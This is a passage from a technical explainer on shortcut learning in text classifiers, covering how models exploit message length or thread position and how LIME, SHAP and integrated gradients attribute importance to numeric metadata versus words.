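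Three other transformers (a larger RoBERTa, ELECTRA and BigBird) behaved the same way on the fully separated Yelp data. All three scored 100% on reviews that followed the length pattern and below 0.03% on reviews that broke it.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but chance can't explain a fall from 97% to zero. A more serious limitation is that the researchers created the imbalance themselves, and they say that most public datasets don't have it. The experiments show that transformers will use length when it predicts the label, but not how often it does so in real data.

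Earlier work that Baillargeon and Lamontagne cite is mixed on whether text models rely on length. One study found that a transformer trained to grade essays used essay length, and another found that recurrent networks, an older type of text model, also learned length. But Warstadt and colleagues concluded in 2020 that RoBERTa comes to rely more on linguistic features than on surface ones such as length if its original training on general text is long enough. That training evidently didn't stop RoBERTa from using length here.

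### Where length is stored inside a model

Baillargeon and Lamontagne looked for the source of the length shortcut by training one part of RoBERTa at a time on length-separated data and leaving the rest unchanged. When they trained only the final classification layers, accuracy was 98% on texts that followed the length pattern and 51% on texts that went against it. These layers receive only the output of the rest of the network, so that output must already have contained usable information about length before this training. When they trained only the middle layers, accuracy was 100% and 0% respectively, the same as when they trained the whole model.

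Training only the embedding layer, which supplies the starting vectors for tokens and token positions, gave about 55% on every test. Baillargeon and Lamontagne found this surprising, since token positions seem an obvious source of length information. But that model had learned almost nothing at all, so the result leaves open whether the middle layers get length from the token positions.

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how to detect machine-written text using the internal vectors of a newer language model, Gemma-2-2b. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's vectors into longer lists of features, most of them zero for any given token, which people can interpret more easily. In each subject area, they compared the longest tenth of human-written texts with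 the shortest tenth and picked the ten features that differed most. A few features were in the top ten for every subject area, including two in layer 16 and one each in layers 18 and 20.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment on RoBERTa's final layers. Kuznetsov and colleagues summed each feature over all the tokens in a text, so a feature that is active on most tokens will have a larger total in a longer text even if it has nothing to do with length. They also describe two other features in the main text as highly sensitive to length, but their results table lists both under unusual punctuation.

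### Why training picks up the easy feature first

Training can favour length or position even when the words predict the label well, partly because the weights for length and position are updated more often. Every message has a thread position, so 1,000 training messages give its weight 1,000 updates, while the weight for "worse" gets 20 if the word occurs in 20 of them. The content that calls for a moderator is also spread over many phrasings, such as "worse", "no better" and "still the same", and the model has to learn each one or learn what they have in common.

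The early lead then slows everything else down. In logistic regression, and in the last layer of most neural classifiers, the update to each weight is proportional to an error signal. Let the margin *m* be the score in the direction of the correct label, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The size of the error signal is

*e* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*)

At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the error signal is 0.5. Suppose the model quickly learns to use thread position, and position alone gives a message a correct margin of 3. The error signal on that message drops to 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047. Updates to the word weights are proportional to this signal, so the message now changes them by about a tenth as much as at the start, even though its words may be excellent evidence for its label.

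If a message breaks the pattern and position gives it a margin of −3, its error signal is 0.953, about twenty times as large as for the messages that position gets right. Suppose position is right for 950 of 1,000 messages and wrong for 50. The 950 have a combined error signal of about 45, and the 50 have one of about 48. The exceptions are 5% of the data but supply about half of the total error signal. They also stop the weight on position from growing, because the two groups push it in opposite directions with about equal force. Baillargeon and Lamontagne's fully separated data had no exceptions, which helps explain why the models learned so little from the text.

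Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. In one of their illustrations, a neural network classifies points arranged in two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped, so that no straight line could divide them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network relied almost entirely on one coordinate, although the other was still informative.

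A smaller error signal slows learning but doesn't stop it. A logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty reaches the same final weights whatever order it learns them in, if it trains for long enough. But developers often stop training when accuracy on held-back data levels off, and if the shortcut works on that data too, this may happen before the model has learned much from the words. Neural networks have the added difficulty of learning useful text features from the same weakened signal.

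In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and varied both properties, for instance by amplifying one feature to make it more available. Networks with even one hidden layer tended to rely on the more available feature when the other was more predictive. Linear models were much less biased towards the more available feature.

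A thread position supplied as a number is about as available as a feature can be, since the model only has to multiply it by a weight. On this account, a neural classifier may rely on position more than the position's predictive accuracy justifies. Hermann and colleagues didn't test this kind of metadata, but Baillargeon and Lamontagne's result with 80% overlap fits the prediction.

### How a shortcut moves through a language model

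Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut through GPT-2. They trained the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. As the shortcut, they planted one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews (0.3%).

That was enough to change the model's predictions. With the original names, the model correctly classified 84% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 54% when the researchers inserted the actor associated with negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell to 33% when they inserted the actor associated with positive reviews. When the names were in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor.

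To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on positive reviews containing the "negative" actor and recorded each component's output. They replaced one component's output at a time with the output it produced for a random name, and measured how much the prediction changed. Most of the effect came from a few attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. These heads copied information from the actor's name directly to the position where the model produces its label, and the most important one was in the last layer. The first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, also contributed by adding information about the name.

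Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides before it has processed the whole review. "Before" refers to the order of the text, since the heads are late in the network. In GPT-2, a token's vector can only contain information from that token and earlier ones. If a review says the writer was excited to see a certain actor but dozed off immediately, the vector for the actor's name contains nothing about dozing off, so a head that takes its evidence from the name misses what follows.

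The components they identified account for only part of the effect. The "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 percentage points. When a random name replaced it, restoring the outputs that these components had produced for the actor's name lowered accuracy by 11.0 points.

The same team turned this into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label over the other, then gives each token *i* the score

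HTA(*i*) = Σ *A*ₕ(*i*) × *D*ₕ(*i*)

summed over the selected heads *h*. *A*ₕ(*i*) is the share of the head's attention that falls on the token. *D*ₕ(*i*) is how far the information in that token would move the score towards one label and away from the other if the head copied it in full. If a head puts 60% of its attention on a name with *D* = 5, the name gets 3.0 from that head. A word with 10% of the attention and *D* = −2 gets −0.2.

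HTA needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000 in these tests. Both distinguished the planted names from random ones well, and did so better than a third method, integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off for flagging a shortcut.

Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a misleading actor from 30 percentage points to 6, and changed accuracy on unaltered reviews by less than one point. With those heads off, the "negative" actor had almost no effect on positive reviews, but the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

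Actors' names are the only shortcut that Eshuijs and colleagues studied in this way. A serialised thread position at the start of the input might behave similarly. In a model like GPT-2, its vector can't contain anything from the message that follows, so any evidence a head takes from that position would be independent of the content. Message length would be harder to trace, since no single token contains it. HTA also has trouble when a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its final full stop, because HTA would then attribute the prediction to the full stop.

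### Whether larger models avoid shortcuts

A larger model should extract meaning from text more easily, which might make the content more available relative to the shortcut. But it might also detect subtle shortcuts better. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared BERT with three much larger language models, Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b (7b means about 7 billion parameters). They planted shortcuts in reviews and short comments, trained each model, and tested it once with the same pattern and once with the pattern reversed. In one case they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews.

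The table shows how far macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, fell when the pattern reversed. A larger fall means the model relied more on the shortcut.

| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" (Yelp) | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| Style of a famous author (Yelp) | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma, when the task is to rate how it feels in the mouth | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

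The larger models usually relied on the shortcuts less than BERT did, but Llama3-8b did slightly worse than BERT on the beer reviews. Llama2-13b also did worse than the smaller Llama2-7b in all three rows. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models may be more sensitive to subtle patterns, including misleading ones.

Llama2-13b's fall of 0.562 is the largest in the table, but it wasn't statistically significant, so the result probably varied a lot between training runs. Llama2-7b looks very robust to "honestly", but it may have avoided the shortcut partly because it learned less from the training data overall. It scored only 0.514 with the pattern intact, compared with 0.625 for BERT.

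Zhou and colleagues tested words, styles and topics, but not message length or thread position. Their models are also small and old by current standards. The results give us reason not to assume that a bigger model will ignore a numeric shortcut, but finding out how much a current model relies on one requires testing that model.

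## How explanation methods score a number against many words

Developers often start with an explanation tool to find out which features a trained classifier uses, since it can explain a single prediction without retraining the model. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are common choices for neural networks.

All three methods compare the model's output with and without a feature. A tool can delete a word, but every message has a thread position, so the tool has to replace the position with a different one. The scores also depend on what the tool counts as one feature.

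### LIME

LIME imitates the classifier with a linear model that only has to be accurate for inputs similar to the message it explains. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text. The tool makes thousands of copies of the message, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits the linear model

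*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy contains feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and φᵢ is the feature's score. The fit minimises the squared error, summed over all the copies:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The classifier's output for the copy is *f*(*z*). The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and the developer sets σ to control how quickly. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a fixed number of features, such as ten, and scores only those.

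LIME deletes a word to make it absent. For numbers, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats LIME as replacing an absent value with the feature's average.

LIME's deletions are random, so two runs on the same message can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. A small gap between two features' scores may disappear when the developer runs LIME again.

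LIME can reveal a metadata shortcut when the metadata consists of words it can delete. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

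### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To score a feature, imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time and recording how much the output changes when this feature joins. The change may depend on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

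φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with every feature absent. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property, give zero to missing features, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof assumes that *v*(*S*) has already been defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the definition of an absent feature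 is often the most consequential choice.

A message with 40 words, a thread position and a word count has 42 features, and so about 4.4 trillion possible sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids running the model on all of them. It samples some of the sets and fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, with the weight

π(*z*) = (*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*) ]

where *k* is the number of features present and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. Over all the sets, this weighting gives exact Shapley values. LIME's usual weighting doesn't, so LIME's scores need not add up to the prediction, and adding the scores of the words won't necessarily give the contribution of the text.

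SHAP tools for text delete absent words or replace them with a mask token. For an absent number, they usually take values from other messages and average the outputs. If the model is linear and the tool draws these values without regard to the features still present, the score is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

Suppose the reply classifier subtracts 0.3 from its score for each step down the thread, and the average position is 5. Thread position then gets an attribution of −0.3 × (1 − 5) = 1.2 in an opening message and zero in a message at position 5, although the model applies the same rule to both. The attribution therefore depends on how far the value is from the average as well as on how the model uses it.

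### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the input with a single baseline input chosen by the developer. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of feature *i* as

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

where *x* is the input and *x*′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from the baseline to the real message. At each point the tool measures the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the feature. It averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in the feature. In practice, 20 to 300 points are usually enough. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

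For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word's vector is all zeros. No real message has such vectors, but they argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

Zero is a riskier baseline for a number. For a linear model the formula reduces to *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ), so an opening message with a baseline of 0 gets −0.3 × (1 − 0) = −0.3 for thread position. Position 1 gives a message a higher classifier score than any other position, but the result is negative because the formula compares it with a position 0 that doesn't exist. If the developers subtracted the mean from each position, a baseline of 0 stands for the average position, and the result is 1.2 again.

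| Method | How a word becomes absent | How a number becomes absent |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletion | Replacement with its average |
| SHAP | Deletion or a mask token | Replacement with values from other messages |
| Integrated gradients | Its vector shrinks to zero | Its value moves to a chosen baseline |

Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all the way along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half, because neither can raise the output while the other is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

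The paper that introduced integrated gradients claimed that it is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves new uniqueness results under different assumptions. Neither the original claims nor the new results establish which baseline a developer should use for thread position.

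### One position against forty words

Suppose the reply classifier scores a 40-word opening message 4.0 above its baseline. The model only adds contributions, and the tool divides the 4.0 as follows.

| Part of the input | Number of features | Score of each | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 60% |
| Thread position | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Word count | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% |

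Thread position ranks first in a bar chart of single features, with a score 20 times that of any word, although the words together contribute twice as much as thread position.

Showing only the top features, as is usual, makes the text look even weaker. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) note in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that people typically look at only the features with the largest absolute scores. A top-ten list for this message would contain thread position, word count and eight of the words. The list would omit the other 32 words, so the text's scores would add up to 0.48, or 23% of the list's total.

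The factor of 20 also depends on the units the tool uses for text, although the classifier's predictions do not. If the tool scored word pieces, and every word had two pieces of equal weight, each piece would get 0.03 and thread position's score would be 40 times as large. If it scored sentences, and the message had two of equal weight, each would get 1.2, the same as thread position.

### Scoring the text as a group

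The simplest remedy is to add the words' scores. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues do this when they merge overlapping phrases in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020). In their example, "called the customer" has a score of 0.5 and "customer service" has 1.2, so "called the customer service" gets 1.7. They chose addition because it keeps the total unchanged, and it worked better than taking the maximum in their experiments on product reviews.

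A developer can instead treat the whole text as one group of features and calculate a Shapley value for each group. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives the formula, which is the ordinary one with groups in place of single features. The text, the position and the word count make three groups, so the developer has eight sets to evaluate instead of 4.4 trillion. In the example, the groups get 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4, and the text now ranks first.

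These values match the sums because the model only adds contributions. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two approaches agree under certain conditions, and uses simulations to show how they differ otherwise. They can differ when words and metadata have an effect only in combination. Suppose a classifier adds 1.2 to a message's score if it contains "still" and "same" and comes late in its thread, and adds nothing if any of the three is missing. The feature added last contributes the whole 1.2, and each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.4. The two words together get 0.8, twice as much as position. If the words are treated as one group, the group and position are each last in half of the orders, so each gets 0.6.

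Grouping words can raise the score of thread position as well as lower it. If the combination needed nine words instead of two, thread position would get 0.12 when the tool scores the words separately and 0.6 when it groups them.

Owen values keep the group totals and also divide each total among the group's members. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes a two-step procedure that divides the payoff among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent definition that averages only over orders that keep each group's members together. In the example, this excludes the two orders in which position comes between "still" and "same". Position is last in two of the four remaining orders and each word is last in one, so position gets 0.6 and each word gets 0.3.

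*Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends Owen values when several signals belong to the same channel of evidence, as in its fraud detection example. The words of a message seem to fit that description. But ranking features by Owen value still puts position above either word, so developers also need to display the group totals.

Owen values also need fewer comparisons than ordinary Shapley values. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives the example of six features in groups of two, three and one. For a feature in the group of two, the Owen value takes eight comparisons and the Shapley value takes 32.

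### When words cancel out

Words can push a prediction in opposite directions. Suppose 25 words in a message score +0.1 each, the other 15 score −0.1 each, and thread position scores 1.2. The words' signed scores sum to 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, which is less than position's score, but their absolute values sum to 4.0, which is more than three times position's score.

The signed sum is the better measure of how much the text moved a prediction. But it can be close to zero even when the classifier depends heavily on the text. In a message that describes both a relapse and a recovery, for example, positive and negative scores can cancel out, even though changing a few words could change the prediction a lot. The sum of absolute values captures this dependence, but it also adds up errors. If 40 words had no real effect and the tool gave them random scores with an average size of 0.05, their absolute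 values would add up to 2.0, while a single number like thread position would get only one such error.

Sundararajan and colleagues used signed sums in a chemistry example, where pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a prediction and all other pairs contributed −3%. An absolute sum would have hidden that the other pairs slightly lowered the score.

To summarise many messages, developers can add the words' scores within each message, take the absolute value of each total, and average the results over the messages. This prevents a total of +1.0 in one message from cancelling a total of −1.0 in another, without adding up the errors in individual words' scores as if they were all positive.

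### Where the effect of length goes

Message length is harder to score than thread position, because a model can infer length from the text. Suppose a classifier isn't given a word count but has learned to add 0.02 to its output for every word. Its output for a 40-word message is then 0.8 higher than for an empty one because of length alone.

If the tool deletes words, each deletion also shortens the message, which lowers the score by 0.02 in addition to the word's own effect. A word with no effect of its own, such as "the", gets 0.02. If "worse" contributes 0.30 by itself, it gets 0.32. The chart includes length's full effect of 0.8, but spread evenly over 40 words, with no bar labeled "length". A developer might suspect a length effect if nearly all the common, uninformative words have small scores with the same sign.

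If the tool replaces words with mask tokens, every copy still has 40 tokens. Assuming the classifier counts mask tokens like any others, it adds 0.8 to every copy's score, including the copy with all the words masked. The tool therefore includes the 0.8 in the constant φ₀ and attributes none of it to any word.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of removing words, including deletion, mask-like tokens, and replacement with words suggested by BERT. They note that LIME's copies of a text lose half their tokens on average. A 40-word message therefore shrinks to about 20 words, and if the classifier uses length, the explanation will partly describe how it treats short messages.

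The result also depends on how many words the tool deletes at once. Suppose the classifier adds 0.8 to the score of any message longer than 30 words. Deleting one word from a 40-word message leaves 39, so a tool that deletes one word at a time gives every word a score of zero for length. Shapley values also account for deletions that leave 30 words or fewer. All 40 words contribute equally to crossing the threshold, so each gets 0.02.

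Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar limit on explanations of images. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", an explanation made only by removing patches of the picture can't express that rule. Message length, like sepia tone, is a property of the whole input.

Supplying the word count as a separate feature can also cause a problem if the tool deletes words but leaves the count unchanged. The classifier may then receive "words: 40" with a text of 12 words, a mismatch that never occurred in training. This doesn't matter for a model that only adds contributions, but a neural network may have learned to use the text and the count together, and its output for a contradictory input may be a poor guide to how it classifies real messages.

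The developer could update the word count in every copy to match the text. Deleting a word would then also lower the count, so the method would attribute the effect of length to the words and give the count no separate score. The developer could instead treat the text and its word count as one group, which avoids the contradiction but can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

The two approaches can give message length scores with opposite signs. Suppose messages average 20 words and the model adds 0.02 per word through the supplied count. The count's score is then 0.02 × (40 − 20) = 0.4 in the 40-word example, but 0.02 × (10 − 20) = −0.2 for a 10-word message. If the tool instead deletes the 10 words and updates the count, the words' scores include a total of +0.2 for length, because the tool compares the message with an empty one.

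### Two features with the same information

Metadata features often overlap. A forum's database might have one field that marks the first message in a thread and another that marks messages with no parent. The two fields would always have the same value, so a model could use only one of them.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through a case like this. Features A and B are both 1 in half of the examples and both 0 in the other half. The model's output is the value of A. The table shows the average output for an example in which both features are 1, depending on how the tool fills in absent values.

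| Features present | Absent values drawn independently | Absent values drawn to match the present ones |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when B is present and A is absent. If the tool draws A independently of B, A is 0 half the time and the average output is 0.5. If it preserves the correlation, it always sets A to 1 when B is 1.

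With independent draws, adding A always raises the output by 0.5 and adding B never changes it, so A gets 0.5 and B gets zero. With draws that preserve the correlation, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 0.5, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses B.

Thread position can also get a score only because it is correlated with words. Suppose a classifier reads only the text and gives a higher score to messages that contain questions, which are more common at the start of a thread. If an explanation tool accounts for this correlation, it treats a question as more likely when a message is in position 1, which raises the expected output. Thread position then gets a positive score, even though changing it would not affect the prediction.

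### Which way of drawing absent values is right

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling, which draws feature values in a way that respects the correlations between features. Because this is hard to calculate, they approximated it by drawing features independently. Other researchers later tried to estimate the conditional version more accurately.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is itself the right method. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers that a program receives about it. A message can't move within its thread without other things changing, but anyone can change the position in the classifier's input and leave the other inputs alone. An explanation of the classifier should measure the effect of such changes, so the tool should not infer the features it drops from the ones it keeps. The values for the dropped features can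 still all come from the same donor message, which preserves the correlations among them.

The main objection is that independent draws produce impossible inputs. For example, a tool might keep the text "Thanks, that worked" but move it to position 1, the start of the thread. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) credits this objection to Frye and colleagues. The problem matters most for flexible models such as neural networks, whose outputs may be erratic for unfamiliar combinations. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues speculated that Shapley values could contain artefacts for this reason.

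Chen and colleagues replied to both sides that the choice between independent draws, which are "true to the model", and conditional draws, which are "true to the data", depends on the purpose. They used health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which wasn't an input, scored zero with independent draws but got some credit with conditional draws because it correlates with the inputs.

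They then tested each method on a task that seemed to suit it. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring. Rankings from independent draws lowered the predicted risk much more than the other rankings did. This follows almost directly from the formula, because a linear model's output falls by exactly *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average) when a feature moves to its average. The result confirms that these scores describe what the model does, but it isn't an independent test.

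For the other task, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional draws spread the credit over the group and identified more of the 40 genes than independent draws did. The researchers also point out that independent draws can spread the credit too if the model itself spreads its weights over correlated genes.

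*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates a feature's direct effect on a prediction from its indirect effects, because changing one feature in the real world may change another. If people write shorter messages later in a thread, moving a message to a later position could affect the prediction directly through the position and indirectly through the length. To use the method, somebody has to specify which features cause which.

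Replacing words raises the same disagreement. BERT predicts replacements from the surrounding text, so it usually returns the original word when that word is easy to guess. Pham and colleagues give the example of "hot air balloons", where BERT assigned "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose every other replacement would lower a classifier's output by 0.6. The average fall is then 0.0003 × 0.6 = 0.00018, so "hot" gets almost no credit even though the classifier depends on it heavily.

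Independent draws are better for testing whether a classifier relies on thread position, because a feature that the model never reads should get a score of zero. Developers should still check the altered inputs for impossible combinations. Conditional draws suit other questions, such as whether a classifier that doesn't receive thread position has picked up something related to it from the text. Chen and colleagues suggest using them in a similar way to detect proxies for sensitive features that developers have left out of a model, though they concede that a simple correlation analysis can also do this.

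### What a high score for thread position means

Suppose a SHAP chart made with independent draws assigns 1.2 to thread position for an opening message, more than to any single word. This means that position 1 raised the message's score by an average of 1.2 compared with the positions of the messages used as substitutes. If the tool has sampled enough copies and the altered inputs are reasonable, this is evidence that the model relies on thread position for this message. With conditional draws, the same value could come entirely from words correlated with thread position.

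The explanation method's score for position does not measure the effect of any particular edit. In the linear example, moving the message from position 1 to position 2 lowers the classifier's score by 0.3, and moving it from position 1 to position 6 lowers it by 1.5. Either move changes the decision only if it takes the classifier's score below the threshold. The effect may also be different for another message, especially if the model combines position with the text.

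Any comparison between thread position and the text as a whole holds only for the substitute inputs and feature groups used to make it. Part of the text's score may also come from its length.

The score alone can't show that thread position is a shortcut. None of the three methods uses the correct label when it explains a prediction, so a feature can get a high score whether it makes the classifier more accurate or less. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values across messages, can measure the effect on accuracy.

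## What attribution studies of mixed inputs have found

Few researchers have applied attribution methods to classifiers that take both text and numbers, and their results differ on which input ranks as more important. Much of the difference comes from how the classifier combines the two inputs, how the attribution method masks them, and whether it scores the text as a whole or piece by piece.

### How the combining method changes the ranking

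Burton and Al Moubayed made the broadest comparison. They used nine of the datasets that Shi and colleagues had assembled, including toxic comments, film genres, fake job postings and Kickstarter projects. They fine-tuned four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa and DeBERTa) on each dataset and combined text with numbers in five ways: a stacked model, a serialised input, and a weighted average with the text model's weight *w* set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For each dataset, they then used SHAP to explain every model's predictions on the same 100 test examples.

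SHAP uses components called maskers to simulate missing features. The existing maskers handled either text or numbers, so the researchers wrote one that handles both. It masks each kind of input in the usual way, replacing masked numbers with values from 100 training examples, and only then builds the model's input. The same procedure therefore works with every method of combining text and numbers.

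A text column such as a film's description contains many word pieces, and each has a score for each label. The importance of a column *f* is

importance(*f*) = Σₗ | Σₜ score(*t*, *l*) |

The inner sum runs over the column's word pieces *t* and the outer sum over the labels *l*. A whole description therefore gets one value, just as a runtime does. For each example, the researchers then calculated

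Δ = median importance of the text columns − median importance of the other columns

A positive Δ means the typical text column matters more than the typical numeric or categorical column. The median Δ over the 100 examples was computed for each model, and these medians were then averaged over datasets and language models.

| How the model combines text and numbers | Mean Δ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
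| Stacked model | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.25 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average, *w* = 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Serialised input | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Same serialised models, ordinary text masker | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Burton and Al Moubayed suggest that stacked models favour the numbers because they receive them twice, though they didn't test this.

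The rise across the weighted averages follows from arithmetic. Each column enters only one of the two models, and the Shapley values of a weighted sum are the weighted sums of the separate values. So

score of a word = *w* × its score in the text model

score of a number = (1 − *w*) × its score in the metadata model

Raising *w* from 0.25 to 0.75 triples every word's score and cuts every number's score to a third, so the ratio of word scores to number scores grows ninefold even though neither model has changed.

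Burton's doctoral thesis, *Natural Language and Multimodal Text-Tabular Explanations using Large Language Models and SHAP* (2024), lists the five most important columns for each model. In the task of predicting whether a film is a drama, the film's rating ranked first and its description fifth when DistilBERT had a weight of 0.25, but the description ranked first when the weight was 0.75. The two versions had almost identical AUCs, 0.853 and 0.852, so performance was no basis for preferring either ranking.

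The averages in the table warrant some caution because their standard deviations are larger than most of the differences between them. This is partly because scores are on very different scales across datasets. Burton's chart axes run to 0.75 for fake job postings but only to 0.06 for toxic comments, so datasets with large scores count for more in the average.

The rows also cover different datasets. Burton and Al Moubayed left out 17 of their 216 experiments because the models performed badly, which removed the salary and wine datasets from the stacked row. Text columns lead most of the rankings on those two datasets, so the stacked average might not have been negative if they had been included.

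Medians can also hide a single dominant non-text column, which is the pattern that worries developers. The Airbnb dataset has 35 numeric and categorical columns. If most of them matter little, their median importance is close to zero, and Δ can be positive even when one of them outranks every text column. On that dataset, room type ranked first in all the stacked models and, with the new masker, in all the serialised ones.

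Comparisons within one dataset avoid the problems of scale and missing experiments. For BERT on fake job postings, the median Δ was −0.05 for the stacked model, between 0.09 and 0.46 for the weighted averages, and 0.69 for the serialised model. Depending on the dataset, the combining method and masker accounted for 26% to 63% of the variation in Δ, and the choice of language model for 5% to 32%. Some of that difference arises because changing the language model in a weighted average leaves the metadata model unchanged.

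### When the tool treats numbers as words

The last two rows of the table describe the same trained models and differ only in the masker, yet the text's average lead falls by almost half from one to the other. For BERT on fake job postings, the lead falls from 0.69 to 0.02.

In the film data, for example, part of the serialised input reads "Year: 2010 | Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8 | Votes 157499". To save computation, the tool hides neighbouring tokens in groups, and the text masker doesn't account for field boundaries. One group ran from the 98 to partway through the rating. Hiding it left a runtime of 8 minutes, with the 8 coming from the end of 6.8. The group's score therefore comes from comparing the real film with an eight-minute film that has no rating.

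The text masker also scores the field names, such as "Runtime (Minutes):", which are the same in every example. In one film model that Burton examined, the description ranked first, its field name ranked second, and other field names took the next six places. For every column except the description, the name scored higher than the value.

Burton treats these scores as errors, since a name that is the same for every film can't distinguish one film from another. The scores may still carry some information, because a model can't interpret 98 without knowing that it is a runtime. Hiding the name therefore removes part of the number's effect, and SHAP divides that effect between the name and the number. Burton also found that names tended to score higher when their values did. In the reply classifier, using a text masker could similarly give the word "position" a high score and the number after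 it a low one.

To compare whole rankings, Burton and Al Moubayed used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

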